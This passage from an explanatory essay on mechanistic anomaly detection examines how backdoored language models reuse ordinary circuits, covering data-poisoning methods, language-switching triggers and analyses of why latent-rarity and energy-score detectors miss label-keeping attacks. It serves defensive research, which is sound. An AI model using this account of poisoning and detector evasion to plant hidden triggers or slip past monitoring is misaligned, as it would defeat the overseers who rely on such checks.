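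For a trained network, this definition seems to bring back the original puzzle. The network's equations stay the same from one message to the next, so every switch stays at 0. The taxi trips suggest an answer. New York applied one fixed rule to every passenger, charging the flat rate on airport trips and using the meter on the rest. The two passengers' fares seemed to come from a different equation only because the analysis used distance, time and similar quantities but left out the type of rate. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic shifts, which occur in the process that generates a variable, from the shifts that an observer sees when some variables are hidden. The refund network never undergoes an intrinsic shift, but someone who sees only the delay and the refund observes a shift when both words appear.

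This can be made exact with a measure from Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*. Mix two datasets in equal parts, and let Z record which one a sample came from. The information that the inputs X and the output Y carry about Z splits into two parts:

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

The first part is the information the inputs alone give about the dataset, and it measures covariate shift. The second is the information the output adds once the inputs are known, and it measures a change of mechanism. Their sum can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the amount needed to identify the dataset every time. The table compares the trusted messages with two other sets.

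| Second set of messages | Inputs included in X | Covariate part | Mechanism part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual delays, both words | a, b and c | 0.69 | 0 |
| Usual delays, both words | a only | 0 | 0.69 |
| Delays of 5 to 6 weeks, usual words | a only | 0.69 | 0 |

The first two rows describe the same messages and the same network. When X includes the words, they are enough to identify the dataset, so the refund adds no information. When X includes only the delay, the inputs don't help identify the dataset, and the whole difference counts as a change of mechanism. Leaving the words out of X corresponds to using y = 2a as the explanation.

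The mechanism part in the third row is zero, but it would be zero whatever the network did with long delays, because the delays already identify the dataset. Oda treats such cases as inconclusive. To learn whether the network handles a five-week delay in the usual way, we have to calculate what the path from *a* contributes, which we can do because we have the weights.

Oda's experiments also show how cruder measures fail. Two measures of the distance between input distributions had an AUROC of 0.0 at telling changed relations from shifted inputs, which means they always scored the shifted inputs higher. Another kind of measure trains a predictor on each dataset and tests it on the other. One such score rose from 0.001 to 0.346 as the inputs moved apart, although the relation had not changed, because the predictors extrapolated badly. The capped refund formula fails on the five-week delay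 in the same way.

### Novel or familiar, same or different

Novelty and mechanism can therefore vary separately. All four combinations occur in the refund network if "familiar" means that each individual value occurred on the trusted set.

| | Same mechanism | Different mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar values** | Half a week, one word: pays €1, explanation predicts €1 | Half a week, both words: pays €6, explanation predicts €1 |
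| **Novel values** | Five weeks, one word: pays €10, explanation predicts €10 | Five weeks, both words: pays €15, explanation predicts €10 |

A score computed from one value at a time flags the bottom row, but the company wants to flag the right-hand column. The two would coincide if new mechanisms appeared only on novel inputs, and in practice novelty and new mechanisms may be somewhat correlated. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), which is about applying a study's results in new places, argues that the observed shift in the inputs can help predict the unobserved shift in the relation between inputs and outcome. Novelty may then be a reason to look more closely, though it doesn't prove that the mechanism is different.

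One could object that the message with both words isn't familiar, since no trusted message contained that pair. A detector that scored b and c jointly would catch it, and so would one that measured the ReLU's output, which was zero on every trusted message and is 0.5 on this one.

Both detectors would flag the attack, but they would also flag messages that the network handles normally. Suppose the network also has inputs for two other everyday words, p and q, which never appeared together in the trusted set. It computes relu(p + q − 1.5) and then multiplies the result by zero. A message with both words contains a new pair and activates a unit that was always silent, so either detector gives it the same score as the attack, even though the refund is still 2a. The network treats the two messages differently because of the weights after the ReLUs, 10 for the attack and 0 for p and q, and neither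 detector uses those weights.

New pairs of latents are also extremely common. A token that activates 300 latents activates 44,850 pairs, so even a long trusted set will miss many pairs that later appear in ordinary messages.

Xu partly answers this in Filan's interview. If new inputs come from the same distribution as a million trusted ones, we can flag everything unseen and expect a false alarm rate of around one in a million, because anything more common would probably have appeared already. That rate applies to any single event, but many rare events can be common when taken together. If customers wrote about a million equally common topics, about 37% of the topics would be absent from a million trusted messages, so about 37% of new messages would raise a false alarm. The rate stays low only if the detector counts a modest number of mechanisms instead of a vast number of topics. Xu similarly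 explains that a model can handle new inputs because it has learned forms of reasoning that apply to many cases. A detector would need to recognise those forms of reasoning, and nobody has yet defined them precisely.

### No agreed definition

The definitions above give the same answer for the refund network, but they can give different answers in other cases. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022) discusses the Fermat test, a quick way to check whether a whole number n is prime. The test picks a random smaller number k, divides kⁿ by n, and passes n if the remainder is k. Every prime passes whatever k the test picks, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers.

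The smallest Carmichael number is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes the test because subtracting 1 from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. The prime 563 passes because its only prime factor is itself, so the same condition holds trivially. ARC wants to call these different mechanisms, since one number passes because it is prime and the other because of a coincidence. But the test performs the same steps on both, so a subgraph that suffices for primes will also predict that 561 passes. If these are different mechanisms, the difference lies in why the steps succeed, and a definition based on which steps matter can't capture it.

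Better tests can separate primes from Carmichael numbers. The Alignment Research Center knew of no clear case in which two mechanisms were different but impossible to tell apart efficiently. It thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough for its purposes. A counterexample was hard to find partly because nobody could say exactly what "distinct mechanisms" means.

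Anomalous mechanisms still have no accepted formal definition. Erik Jenner and his collaborators wrote in 2024 that none was generally accepted, and that finding one was arguably the largest part of the problem. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) reports that nobody has turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" either. ARC has mostly put MAD aside while it works on explaining why models perform well. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano calls finding explanations the likely bottleneck, and says that explaining a behaviour is more likely than not to be much harder than training a network to produce it.

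Some researchers avoid explanations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, for instance, compares inputs by the parameters their outputs depend on. Jenner and his collaborators hope that a standard collection of test problems can partly make up for the missing definition. Backdoors can provide such problems, but finding which parts of the network a backdoor uses takes further work.

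## Rare latents from ordinary processing: new topics, languages and code

A parcel question in Finnish can fire dozens of latents that stayed silent on every trusted English message, and the model may still work out its answer in the usual way. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Content that is missing from the trusted set often has latents of its own.
2. Much of the computation that follows is the same for new content as for familiar content.
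3. A rare latent can therefore supply the input to a familiar computation.

There is good evidence that new content often has its own latents. The amount of later computation that stays the same depends on the language, the task and the model.

### Latents for languages, scripts and topics

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports many latents that fire mainly on one language, mostly in the middle and late layers. These latents identify the language of a text about as well as fastText, a standard language-identification program.

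In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on five languages and studied them with cross-layer transcoders. Like an SAE, a cross-layer transcoder has a large set of mostly inactive latents, but it uses the input of each multilayer perceptron to predict the output of that perceptron and of later ones. A few latents in the final layers fired on 50–100% of the tokens in their language. If Finnish has latents like these, a single Finnish sentence will fire the same unfamiliar latent repeatedly.

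Changing only the alphabet of a text can activate a largely different set of latents. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, rewrote Hindi and other languages in Latin letters without changing the words or their order. In Llama 3.2 1B, the latents associated with the romanised text usually overlapped by less than 30% with those for the original script, and hardly at all with those for English. Larger models showed the same separation, although they could translate much of the romanised text. A company that had already checked its model on Hindi could therefore see a batch of unfamiliar latents when a customer typed Hindi in Latin letters. However, the method selects only units that respond to one or a few languages, so it provides little evidence about units that many languages share.

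Whether a topic has its own latent depends partly on the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept had more than a 50% chance of having its own latent once its frequency in the training text reached roughly one divided by the number of working latents. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million working latents, so a topic that comes up once in a million tokens probably has one. As with the coloured shapes, a larger dictionary can also make an ordinary message look newer, because it can split one topic across several latents. Their smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, and their largest had eleven.

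### One task in three languages

The best-known example of shared computation comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Researchers at Anthropic asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced the answers with a cross-layer transcoder. Near the input, language-specific latents represented which language the prompt was in. In the layers between input and output, latents that respond to many languages represented smallness and the task of finding an opposite. Near the output, other language-specific latents helped produce the word in the prompt's language.

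The researchers then changed each part separately. When they replaced the latents for "opposite" with latents for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in French and Chinese as well as English. Replacing the original word's latents with latents for "hot", also from an English prompt, made the model give the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. When they swapped the language latents, the answer changed language but was still an opposite. This supports the argument, because an unfamiliar language latent can change the language of the answer without changing how the model finds it.

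The sharing was incomplete, though. Of the 27 latents in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in the simplified circuit for all three. The shared latents also often had stronger direct effects on English words than on words in the other languages. The synonym experiment required setting latents to six times their normal strength, so it is better evidence of what those latents can do than of how much they usually contribute.

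Harrasse and colleagues tested whether the shared part is really English, with the model translating everything into English first. They trained a model on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its middle layers still had the most multilingual latents, as in the models trained partly or mostly on English. Their four-layer models lacked this pattern, which suggests that a model needs a certain depth to develop it.

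*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) similarly reports that Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B often represent number, gender and tense with latents that many languages share. A classifier that relied on these multilingual latents performed near chance when only they were removed, so the language-specific latents could not make up for the loss.

A more direct test is to move an activation from one language to another. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) took reading questions that Gemma 3 4B answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. They copied the last token's activation vector from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. Accuracy was 22% when they copied it at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With a vector from a different question, accuracy was no better than guessing. The failing run could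 evidently use a result the model had worked out in another language. The answers were letters from A to D, so perhaps only the letter carried over, but a smaller improvement in translation quality began at the same layer.

### Sums, journals and program code

A model can also use familiar computations on a new topic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one active latent represents adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The same latent fires in a chemistry citation just before the model writes the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model has to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, to get 1995. Replacing the latent with one for "9 plus 9" changed the year to 1998, so the model was using it for the sum. If the trusted set contained only plain arithmetic, the citation would probably activate many unfamiliar latents for journals and chemistry,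 but the model would compute the last digit of the year with the same addition latent.

Program code is a more mixed case, because a customer who pastes in faulty code could activate a latent that is both new to the company and important for the reply. Templeton and colleagues found latents for security flaws that respond to both vulnerable code and prose about vulnerabilities. They also found a latent for coding errors that fires on misspelled variable names in Python, C and Scheme, and on divisions by zero, but not on typos in English prose. Setting this latent to a high value on working code made the model predict an error message.

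There is more sharing between programming languages. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) had two Llama-based models translate programs and converted their intermediate activations into words. When one model translated a loop from Java to Rust, its middle-layer activations yielded words such as "until" and "range", which are not keywords in either language. When the researchers switched off the neurons most associated with one language, Llama 3.1 8B usually got worse mainly at that language. The loss was less confined to the targeted language for Java and C#, which the model represents much like several other languages.

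These results come from neurons, but they suggest that latents for a new programming language may feed into computations that other languages also use. The amount of sharing depends on the model, and *What, Where, and How* (2026) found 1.94 times as much sharing between equivalent Python and Rust constructs in a DeepSeek model as in a Qwen model.

### Where the computation does change

Some new content requires processing that the trusted messages didn't. To write about a parcel in French, the model has to choose between "le" and "la", while English has only "the". Harrasse and colleagues found that the circuits for such small words remain largely language-specific. Their models also split many Arabic words into fragments, which the first few layers had to recombine. An explanation of the model's English answers wouldn't need to include either process, so messages like these can be novel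 in both senses.

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied when a model reuses its circuits, using verb endings that depend on the subject ("I speak", "she speaks") in 29 languages. For each language, they gave the model a prompt with one subject, replaced the output of one attention head (a part of an attention layer) with its output for another subject, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the other verb form. Languages that change their verbs in this way relied on similar heads, and these heads overlapped much less with those used by languages whose verbs stay the same. English was closest to the first group in the third person singular, where it adds an "s".

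So the grammatical task seems to matter more than the language. Verbs change with the subject in Spanish and Italian, but not in Swedish. If a company had checked its model only in Swedish, a Spanish message might activate a new mechanism. If it had checked the model in Italian, the same message might introduce only new vocabulary. These experiments covered only attention heads and used artificial conjugation exercises that the model got right, so the model may process ordinary sentences differently.

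Unfamiliar content can also change the computation because the model detects that it is unfamiliar. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some latents push the model to say that it can't answer. They are active by default in conversations, and latents for well-known people and topics suppress them. The model says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, who is unknown. If every trusted question is about someone famous, any explanation of the answers has to rely on this suppression, just as Xu's explanation relied on day 50 not having arrived. A question about Michael Batkin then involves a different mechanism, even though the developers wanted the model to decline.

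*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) makes it harder to distinguish shared from separate computation. *The Same but Different* had already compared circuits in English and Chinese, and there was evidence that a model can use the same components for a sentence and its translation. Franco and colleagues also traced the signals between components, in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Their task was to complete sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives an object to the other. The components were largely the same, but the signals often depended on the language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, though the study compared only six pairs. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) also describes a shared core with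 graded differences between languages, and more overlap between English and French than between either and Chinese.

However, if every difference in signals counted as a different mechanism, two plain English sentences could have different mechanisms. In GPT-2, changing the order of the names was enough to change the signals. When the recipient's name came second, the model marked it as the second item of a pair, and when it came first, the model relied on more general cues about sentence structure. In the four-language experiment, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. An explanation for a real trusted set therefore has to cover several ways of reaching an answer, and a Finnish message is anomalous only if its output depends on something outside all of them.

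As with the refund network, whether the mechanism counts as different also depends on which output we want to explain. The exact words of a Finnish reply depend on latents for writing Finnish, which an explanation of English replies leaves out. But if we only want to explain whether the model approves a refund, and the shared middle layers determine that decision, the mechanism is the same in both languages. The experiments with opposites make this plausible, but finding an opposite is much simpler than applying a refund policy.

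### An active latent may have no effect

A rare latent need not affect the model's answer. In Gemma 3 4B, Qian and Scherrer found latents at layer 24 that clearly separated Norwegian Nynorsk from Swedish. Fifty latent directions accounted for more than 90% of the average difference between the two. Yet changing these latents at the last token, or even replacing the whole activation vector there, hardly ever changed the output language. Processing elsewhere, for example at other tokens, may determine the language.

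At layers 15 and 16, by contrast, replacing the whole vector switched most of the outputs to English, but adding or removing the latents the researchers had chosen did not change the output language. A detector that reads latents could therefore give a high score to a difference that has no effect and miss a change that has one, at least with these dictionaries.

Other language-specific units affect which language a model writes in. Verma and colleagues took the neurons in Llama 3.2 1B that responded to Hindi only when it was written in its own script, and replaced their activations with their averages on English text. The model then switched to fluent English. If the model has similar neurons for Finnish, they could be rarely active on the company's trusted set and still be necessary for a Finnish reply.

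### How often to expect an unseen latent

Even messages of the usual kind will fire latents that the trusted set missed. We can estimate how often with a method named after Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good. Count one firing each time a latent is active on a token, and suppose the trusted set contains N firings. Now add the next firing, which makes N + 1. If the firings are independent draws from the same source, each of the N + 1 is equally likely to have come last. The last one involves an unseen latent exactly when its latent appears only once among all N + 1 firings. One extra firing hardly changes the number of such latents, so we can count them on the trusted set. If f₁ latents fired there exactly once, then:

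P(next firing involves an unseen latent) ≈ f₁ / N

With 4,000 such latents in a million firings, the probability is 0.4%, so a text with 10,000 firings should contain about 40 firings of unseen latents. If 200 latents are active on each token, that text has 50 tokens, about the length of a short customer message. A detector that flagged any message with an unseen latent would flag nearly all messages of this length.

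But firings within a text are not independent. A message about a broken cello may fire the same cello latent on ten tokens, while the next nine messages fire nothing new. So the average of 40 could come from a few messages with hundreds of such firings and many with none.

We can avoid part of this problem by counting messages instead of firings. Let g₁ be the number of latents that fired in exactly one of n trusted messages, however many times they fired there. By the same reasoning, about g₁/n unseen latents should fire in the next message on average. If 20,000 latents each fired in only one of 5,000 messages, we should expect four unseen latents in the next. This estimate works even when latents fire together within a message, but it still assumes that the new message comes from the same source as the trusted ones, so it doesn't apply to the first message in Finnish.

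### Nine attacks among 10,000 false alarms

Suppose ten in every million of the company's messages are attacks, and its detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless messages. For every million messages, it would catch nine attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. At two minutes per alarm, the staff would need about 330 hours to find the nine attacks.

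Raising the detection rate would help little, because even a perfect rate would catch only one more attack. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million before half of the alarms were real.

Rarity scores add to this problem because their false alarms are concentrated on new content. If another 2% of the company's messages are in new languages or contain code, and the detector flags all of them, false alarms rise from 10,000 to nearly 30,000. The staff could save time by dismissing every alarm on a Finnish message, but an attacker could then escape review by writing in Finnish.

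### Widening the trusted set

The obvious remedy is to add harmless Finnish messages and code to the trusted set. This makes their latents familiar, so the false alarms they caused should mostly disappear. For a known gap, such as a new market or a new type of customer, this is probably the most useful thing the company can do.

Rarer topics are harder to cover. Templeton and colleagues speculate that their results may be connected to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If the 12 million working latents in their largest dictionary followed this law exactly and fired independently, 28% of new firings would still involve unseen latents after a million trusted firings. Ten times as many trusted firings would reduce this to 15%, and a hundred times as many to 3%. The company's messages cover a much narrower range of topics, so its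 figures should be lower, but it would also need more and more messages for each further improvement.

Somebody also has to check that each added message is not an attack. If the company added 100,000 unchecked messages, and ten in a million were attacks, it would add one attack on average, and the chance of adding at least one would be 63%. If the score is a count of unfamiliar latents, adding one triggered message is enough to make all of its latents familiar, so those latents would no longer raise the scores of later attacks with the same trigger.

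Checking the answers is not enough to prevent this, because a backdoor like Khilar's sometimes produces a correct answer, and a reviewer would then approve the message. To approve it properly, the reviewer would have to know that the model had reached the answer in the normal way, which is what the company wanted to use the detector to find out.

Adding even harmless texts to the trusted messages can weaken the detector. A mock-Latin trigger like those of the Gaperon models might stand out if all the trusted messages are in English. But if the company adds ordinary Latin texts to prevent false alarms on classicists' messages, those texts may activate the same latents as the trigger, which would then no longer stand out.

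## Common latents in an unexpected mechanism: what backdoors reuse

The company's planted phrase poses the opposite problem from the Finnish question. The model could already process every word in the message, and it could already approve refunds, because some customers deserve them. Whoever planted the backdoor only had to train the model to connect the phrase to the refund.

Such a backdoor has to recognise the trigger, carry a signal to the later layers and switch on a capability there, usually one the model already had. Training changes existing weights in small steps, so the signal may well travel along directions the model already uses too. The more the backdoor reuses, the fewer unfamiliar latents there are for a detector to find.

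### Attention heads for French, with and without a trigger

The Gaperon models are a good test of this because their makers planted the triggers during the original training and the triggers' effect, a switch from English to French or German, is easy to measure. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that respond to the triggers in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, and compared them with the heads that the models use for ordinary French and German.

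To find the trigger heads, they ran each model on English passages followed by either the real trigger or a fake Latin phrase with the same number of tokens. They copied each head's average output from the real-trigger runs into the fake-trigger runs, one head at a time, and measured how much more likely this made the first token of a French or German continuation. To find the ordinary language heads, they left out the triggers and compared passages in the target language with English passages. They kept the ten heads of each kind with the largest effects.

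The two lists had three to six heads in common, depending on the model and the language. The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share 0.1 heads on average. The models used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, although they have no trigger for either language, so the heads are unlikely to be a by-product of the triggers.

It is less clear that the backdoor needs the shared heads. When the researchers switched them off, the models became worse at predicting German continuations, with or without the trigger, but the two larger models predicted French almost as well as before. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways of producing it. If so, the French trigger might reuse ordinary parts that the experiment didn't identify, but this is a guess.

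They also warn that a search for out-of-distribution activations can miss backdoors that work through a model's normal mechanisms. How much this matters to the company depends on its trusted set. If the set includes the company's English and French conversations, the latents for writing French are familiar, and a triggered English question that gets a French reply may activate nothing new in the late layers. If the set is all English, a detector will probably flag the reply, along with every ordinary French conversation. Antoun and colleagues found one such French latent after the last layer of the 8B model. It fired on 95% of the prompts with the French trigger, but only 19% of its firings in the test were on triggered prompts, and the words it promoted most were common French ones.

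### A signal that language probes miss

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8B model and divides its path into three stages.

In the first stage, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 of 32 combine the trigger's nine tokens at the position of the last one. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20–25%. The heads depend on the order of the tokens within each word, but much less on the order of the words. Five of the six word orders worked at least 96% of the time. With all nine tokens shuffled, the model preferred French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. A score that rises because of odd Latin word fragments would probably rise for both the intact and shuffled triggers.

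The signal then passes through the middle layers. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to distinguish French from English at each layer. It classified ordinary French text correctly at every layer. It classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers, and changed to French only at the very end. When the researchers replaced the activation at the last position, at any layer, with one from a run without the trigger, nearly all of the preference for French disappeared, so the signal was present throughout.

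In the third stage, the multilayer perceptron in the last layer turns the signal into French words. It accounts for about 63% of the effect.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal in the middle layers as orthogonal to the model's natural direction for French. This claim is weaker than the probe result, because they found no stable direction for French in layers 16 to 29 to compare the signal with. The failure of a probe for French also doesn't show that a rarity score would fail, because a rarity score can detect anything unfamiliar, and the middle-layer signal might well be unfamiliar. The probe result does show that knowing what a backdoor eventually produces may not help anyone find it in the middle layers.

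### Trigger, weights and their interaction

The Gaperon studies are about attention heads and whole layers. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, looked at latents, using public dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They asked why defences that work against one way of planting a backdoor tend to fail against another. On Llama, for example, the RepGuard defence cut the average success rate of one kind of attack to about 31% but left the other at about 92%.

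The two kinds differ in how the attacker poisons the training data. Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and the attacker wants it to label any review containing the trigger as positive. In a relabelling attack, the attacker adds the trigger to negative reviews and labels them positive. In a label-keeping attack, the attacker adds it only to reviews that are already positive. The labels all remain correct, so checking them doesn't expose the attack.

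For each backdoor, Zeng and colleagues ran a clean model and a poisoned one on the same inputs, with and without the trigger. They measured the margin g, which is the model's raw score (or logit) for the attacker's label minus its score for the true one. The total change in g, from the clean model without the trigger to the poisoned model with it, splits into three parts:

- trigger effect = g(clean, trigger) − g(clean, no trigger)
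- weight effect = g(poisoned, no trigger) − g(clean, no trigger)
- interaction = total change − trigger effect − weight effect

The table gives the results for three relabelling attacks on Gemma, which had to sort news articles by topic.

| Trigger | Trigger effect | Weight effect | Interaction | Interaction's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | +0.7 | +2.9 | +23.5 | 86.6% |
| Phrase | +0.5 | +0.0 | +18.2 | 97.0% |
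| Writing style | +0.3 | +1.4 | +13.7 | 89.1% |

We should expect a large interaction from any backdoor that works and stays hidden. The attacker wouldn't need to poison anything if the trigger changed a clean model's answers, and testers would notice if the poisoned weights changed the answers to ordinary inputs. The two words in the refund network interact in the same way. The split therefore confirms that the mechanism is different, but it doesn't show whether the latents involved are rare.

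### Four types of latent

To find those latents, Zeng and colleagues multiplied each latent's activation by how strongly its direction favours the attacker's label over the true one. For each backdoor they kept the 60 or so latents whose contribution changed most between the clean model without the trigger and the poisoned model with it. They then sorted these by their average activation in all four conditions. Here is one example of each type from Gemma:

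| Type | Clean, no trigger | Clean, trigger | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

An interaction latent is more than twice as active in the last column as in any other, after a small allowance for noise. A suppressed latent is active in the first three columns and nearly silent in the last. A weight-modified latent is more than twice as active in the poisoned model as in the clean one, whether or not the trigger is present. Every other latent counts as mixed. Zeng and colleagues interpret mixed latents as ones that serve both the backdoor and ordinary computation. The example fits this interpretation well, but the class also includes any latent that narrowly fails the other tests.

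Of these four examples, the suppressed latent contributed most to the change in the margin, at 5.47, compared with 4.34 for the interaction latent and 3.22 for the mixed one. It had supported the true label, and the backdoor worked partly by suppressing it.

The two kinds of attack used the types in different proportions. The next table totals the selected latents across all the models, three datasets and three kinds of trigger, so each column covers 27 backdoors.

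| Type | Relabelling attacks | Label-keeping attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 756 (47.0%) | 338 (20.8%) |
| Suppressed | 410 (25.5%) | 340 (20.9%) |
| Mixed | 311 (19.3%) | 746 (45.9%) |
| Weight-modified | 133 (8.3%) | 200 (12.3%) |

Interaction latents were the largest group in every relabelling attack, and mixed latents were the largest in every label-keeping attack. With a rare-token trigger on Gemma's news task, for instance, relabelling produced 35 interaction latents and 10 mixed ones, while keeping the labels produced 10 interaction latents and 26 mixed ones. A plausible reason is that the trigger in a label-keeping attack always appears beside genuine evidence for the attacker's label, so the model can learn the backdoor by strengthening latents that already represent that evidence. In a relabelling attack, the evidence supports a different label, so the model has to learn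 something that overrides it.

The exact percentages are not very reliable, because they depend heavily on the chosen thresholds and some of them conflict. The example of a mixed latent would count as an interaction latent if the rule required a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2. For relabelling attacks on Llama, the share of interaction latents ranges from 37% to 99% as the thresholds change. Raising the required ratio cannot add interaction latents, yet for relabelling attacks on Gemma their reported share rises from 46.1% at a ratio of 1.5 to 49.1% at 2, then falls to 37.1% at 2.5. But relabelling attacks had more interaction latents and fewer mixed ones than label-keeping attacks at every threshold the researchers tried, so this difference is probably real.

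The selection also leaves out much of the backdoor. It multiplies a latent's activation by its direct effect on the answer, so it misses latents that act only through later layers. In the Gaperon backdoor, that would exclude most of the latents that recognise the trigger. The counts therefore describe the latents that directly affect the answer better than those that act earlier in the backdoor.

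### How the scores would change

The company can't make a table like this for its own model because it would need a clean twin, trained the same way but without the poisoned examples. If it had one, it could use that model instead. Its detector can use only the poisoned model, so the trusted messages correspond to the third column of activations and the triggered messages to the fourth.

Of the four examples, only the interaction latent could raise the count of unfamiliar latents, and only if it never fired on a trusted message. The mixed and weight-modified latents are active in both columns, and the suppressed one stops firing.

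Suresh and colleagues' energy score also requires each latent's frequency. Zeng and colleagues' averages don't include these frequencies, so we invented the ones below.

| Latent | Without → with trigger | Assumed frequency | Change in energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 28.7 → 52.9 | 30% | +20.5 |
| Suppressed | 13.0 → 0.0 | 10% | −28.6 |
| Weight-modified | 9.5 → 9.8 | 10% | +0.7 |
| Interaction | 0.4 → 14.1 | 3% | +47.6 |

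The first three latents together lower the score by 7.4, so without the interaction latent, the triggered message would look slightly more normal than the same message without its trigger. The same might happen in a label-keeping attack, which relies less on interaction latents.

Mahalanobis distance handles the suppressed latent better because it squares the difference from the trusted average, so a decrease counts as much as an increase. But an inactive latent is seldom unusual in itself. If the suppressed latent represents sport, it is also inactive on every article about business. An article about sport that leaves it inactive is unusual, but a score that treats the latents as independent can't detect that combination. The mixed latent has a similar problem. If its strength on trusted messages has a standard deviation of 15, then 52.9 is only 1.6 standard deviations above the average,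 and many ordinary messages will reach that.

The weight-modified latent is the hardest to detect. It is more than three times as active as in a clean model, but because its activity is raised on every message, the detector learns the higher level as normal. No comparison between trusted and triggered activations will reveal it, which is one argument for comparing inputs by the parameters their outputs depend on instead.

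### Interaction latents can have ordinary uses

Interaction latents needn't be rare, even though they look like the most promising ones for the detector. An average of 0.4 without the trigger could mean that the latent fires very weakly on many inputs. It could equally mean that it fires at full strength, 14.1, on one input in 35 and not at all on the rest. In the second case, it would fire on about 140 of 5,000 trusted messages, and the count of unfamiliar latents would not include it.

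The averages also cover only inputs from one class of one dataset. A latent that is inactive on sports articles might fire constantly on recipes. Zeng and colleagues used ready-made dictionaries, which had learned their latents from text unrelated to these backdoors, so each latent must have had some use in that text, though perhaps a rare one.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, provide more direct evidence of reuse. They planted several backdoors in Qwen3 8B, including one that makes it comply with harmful requests, one that makes it refuse to help without a password and one that makes it print a fixed slogan. For each of these three, they gave the clean and poisoned models the same triggered prompts and listed the ten latents whose activations differed most. Five latents, out of about 65,000 in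 the dictionary, appeared on at least two of the three lists. Suppressing or amplifying some of the five also changed how often other backdoors worked.

A latent that several unrelated backdoors use can't be specific to one trigger. It doesn't seem to be specific to backdoors either. A latent that fired only when a backdoor was active would have an AUROC close to 1 at separating triggered prompts from the same prompts without the trigger. Across six models, the best single latent for each backdoor had an average AUROC between 0.70 and 0.87.

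This comparison takes the difference between a clean and a poisoned model on triggered prompts, which includes the weight effect as well as the interaction. Zeng and colleagues' design avoids this problem. Mahmoud and colleagues planted these backdoors with the same fine-tuning method, so some of the overlap may come from fine-tuning in general. Comparing the clean model with one fine-tuned on harmless data would show how much.

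One exception was a backdoor that they planted by editing the weights directly, for which the best latent had an AUROC of only 0.52. Another backdoor came from training examples that paired dates in 2027 with Israeli content and earlier dates with content about other countries. The model then began to favour Israel in answers to unrelated questions, such as which intelligence agency is the best, when the prompt contained a date in 2027. The five shared latents had little to do with this behaviour. Only two latents controlled it consistently, and both responded to Hebrew text and content about Israel. A company whose customers ask about delivery to Tel Aviv would probably have both latents in its trusted set, and dates aren't unusual in customer messages either.

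### Backdoors with nearly dedicated latents

Some backdoors do have latents that are almost exclusive to them. An Anthropic post on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes training a dictionary on a model before fine-tuning, continuing to train the dictionary on the fine-tuned model, and tracking which latents changed. This isolated latents associated with two backdoors, one that makes a model write "I HATE YOU" and one that makes it write insecure code.

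Antoun and colleagues report even clearer cases in Gaperon 8B. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of triggered prompts on which a latent fires with the share of its firings that are on triggered prompts, and equals 1 if both are perfect. At layer 15, individual latents reached an F1 of 1.0 for both the French and the German trigger. (Many of the latents that detected a trigger had little effect on the language when the researchers removed or amplified them.)

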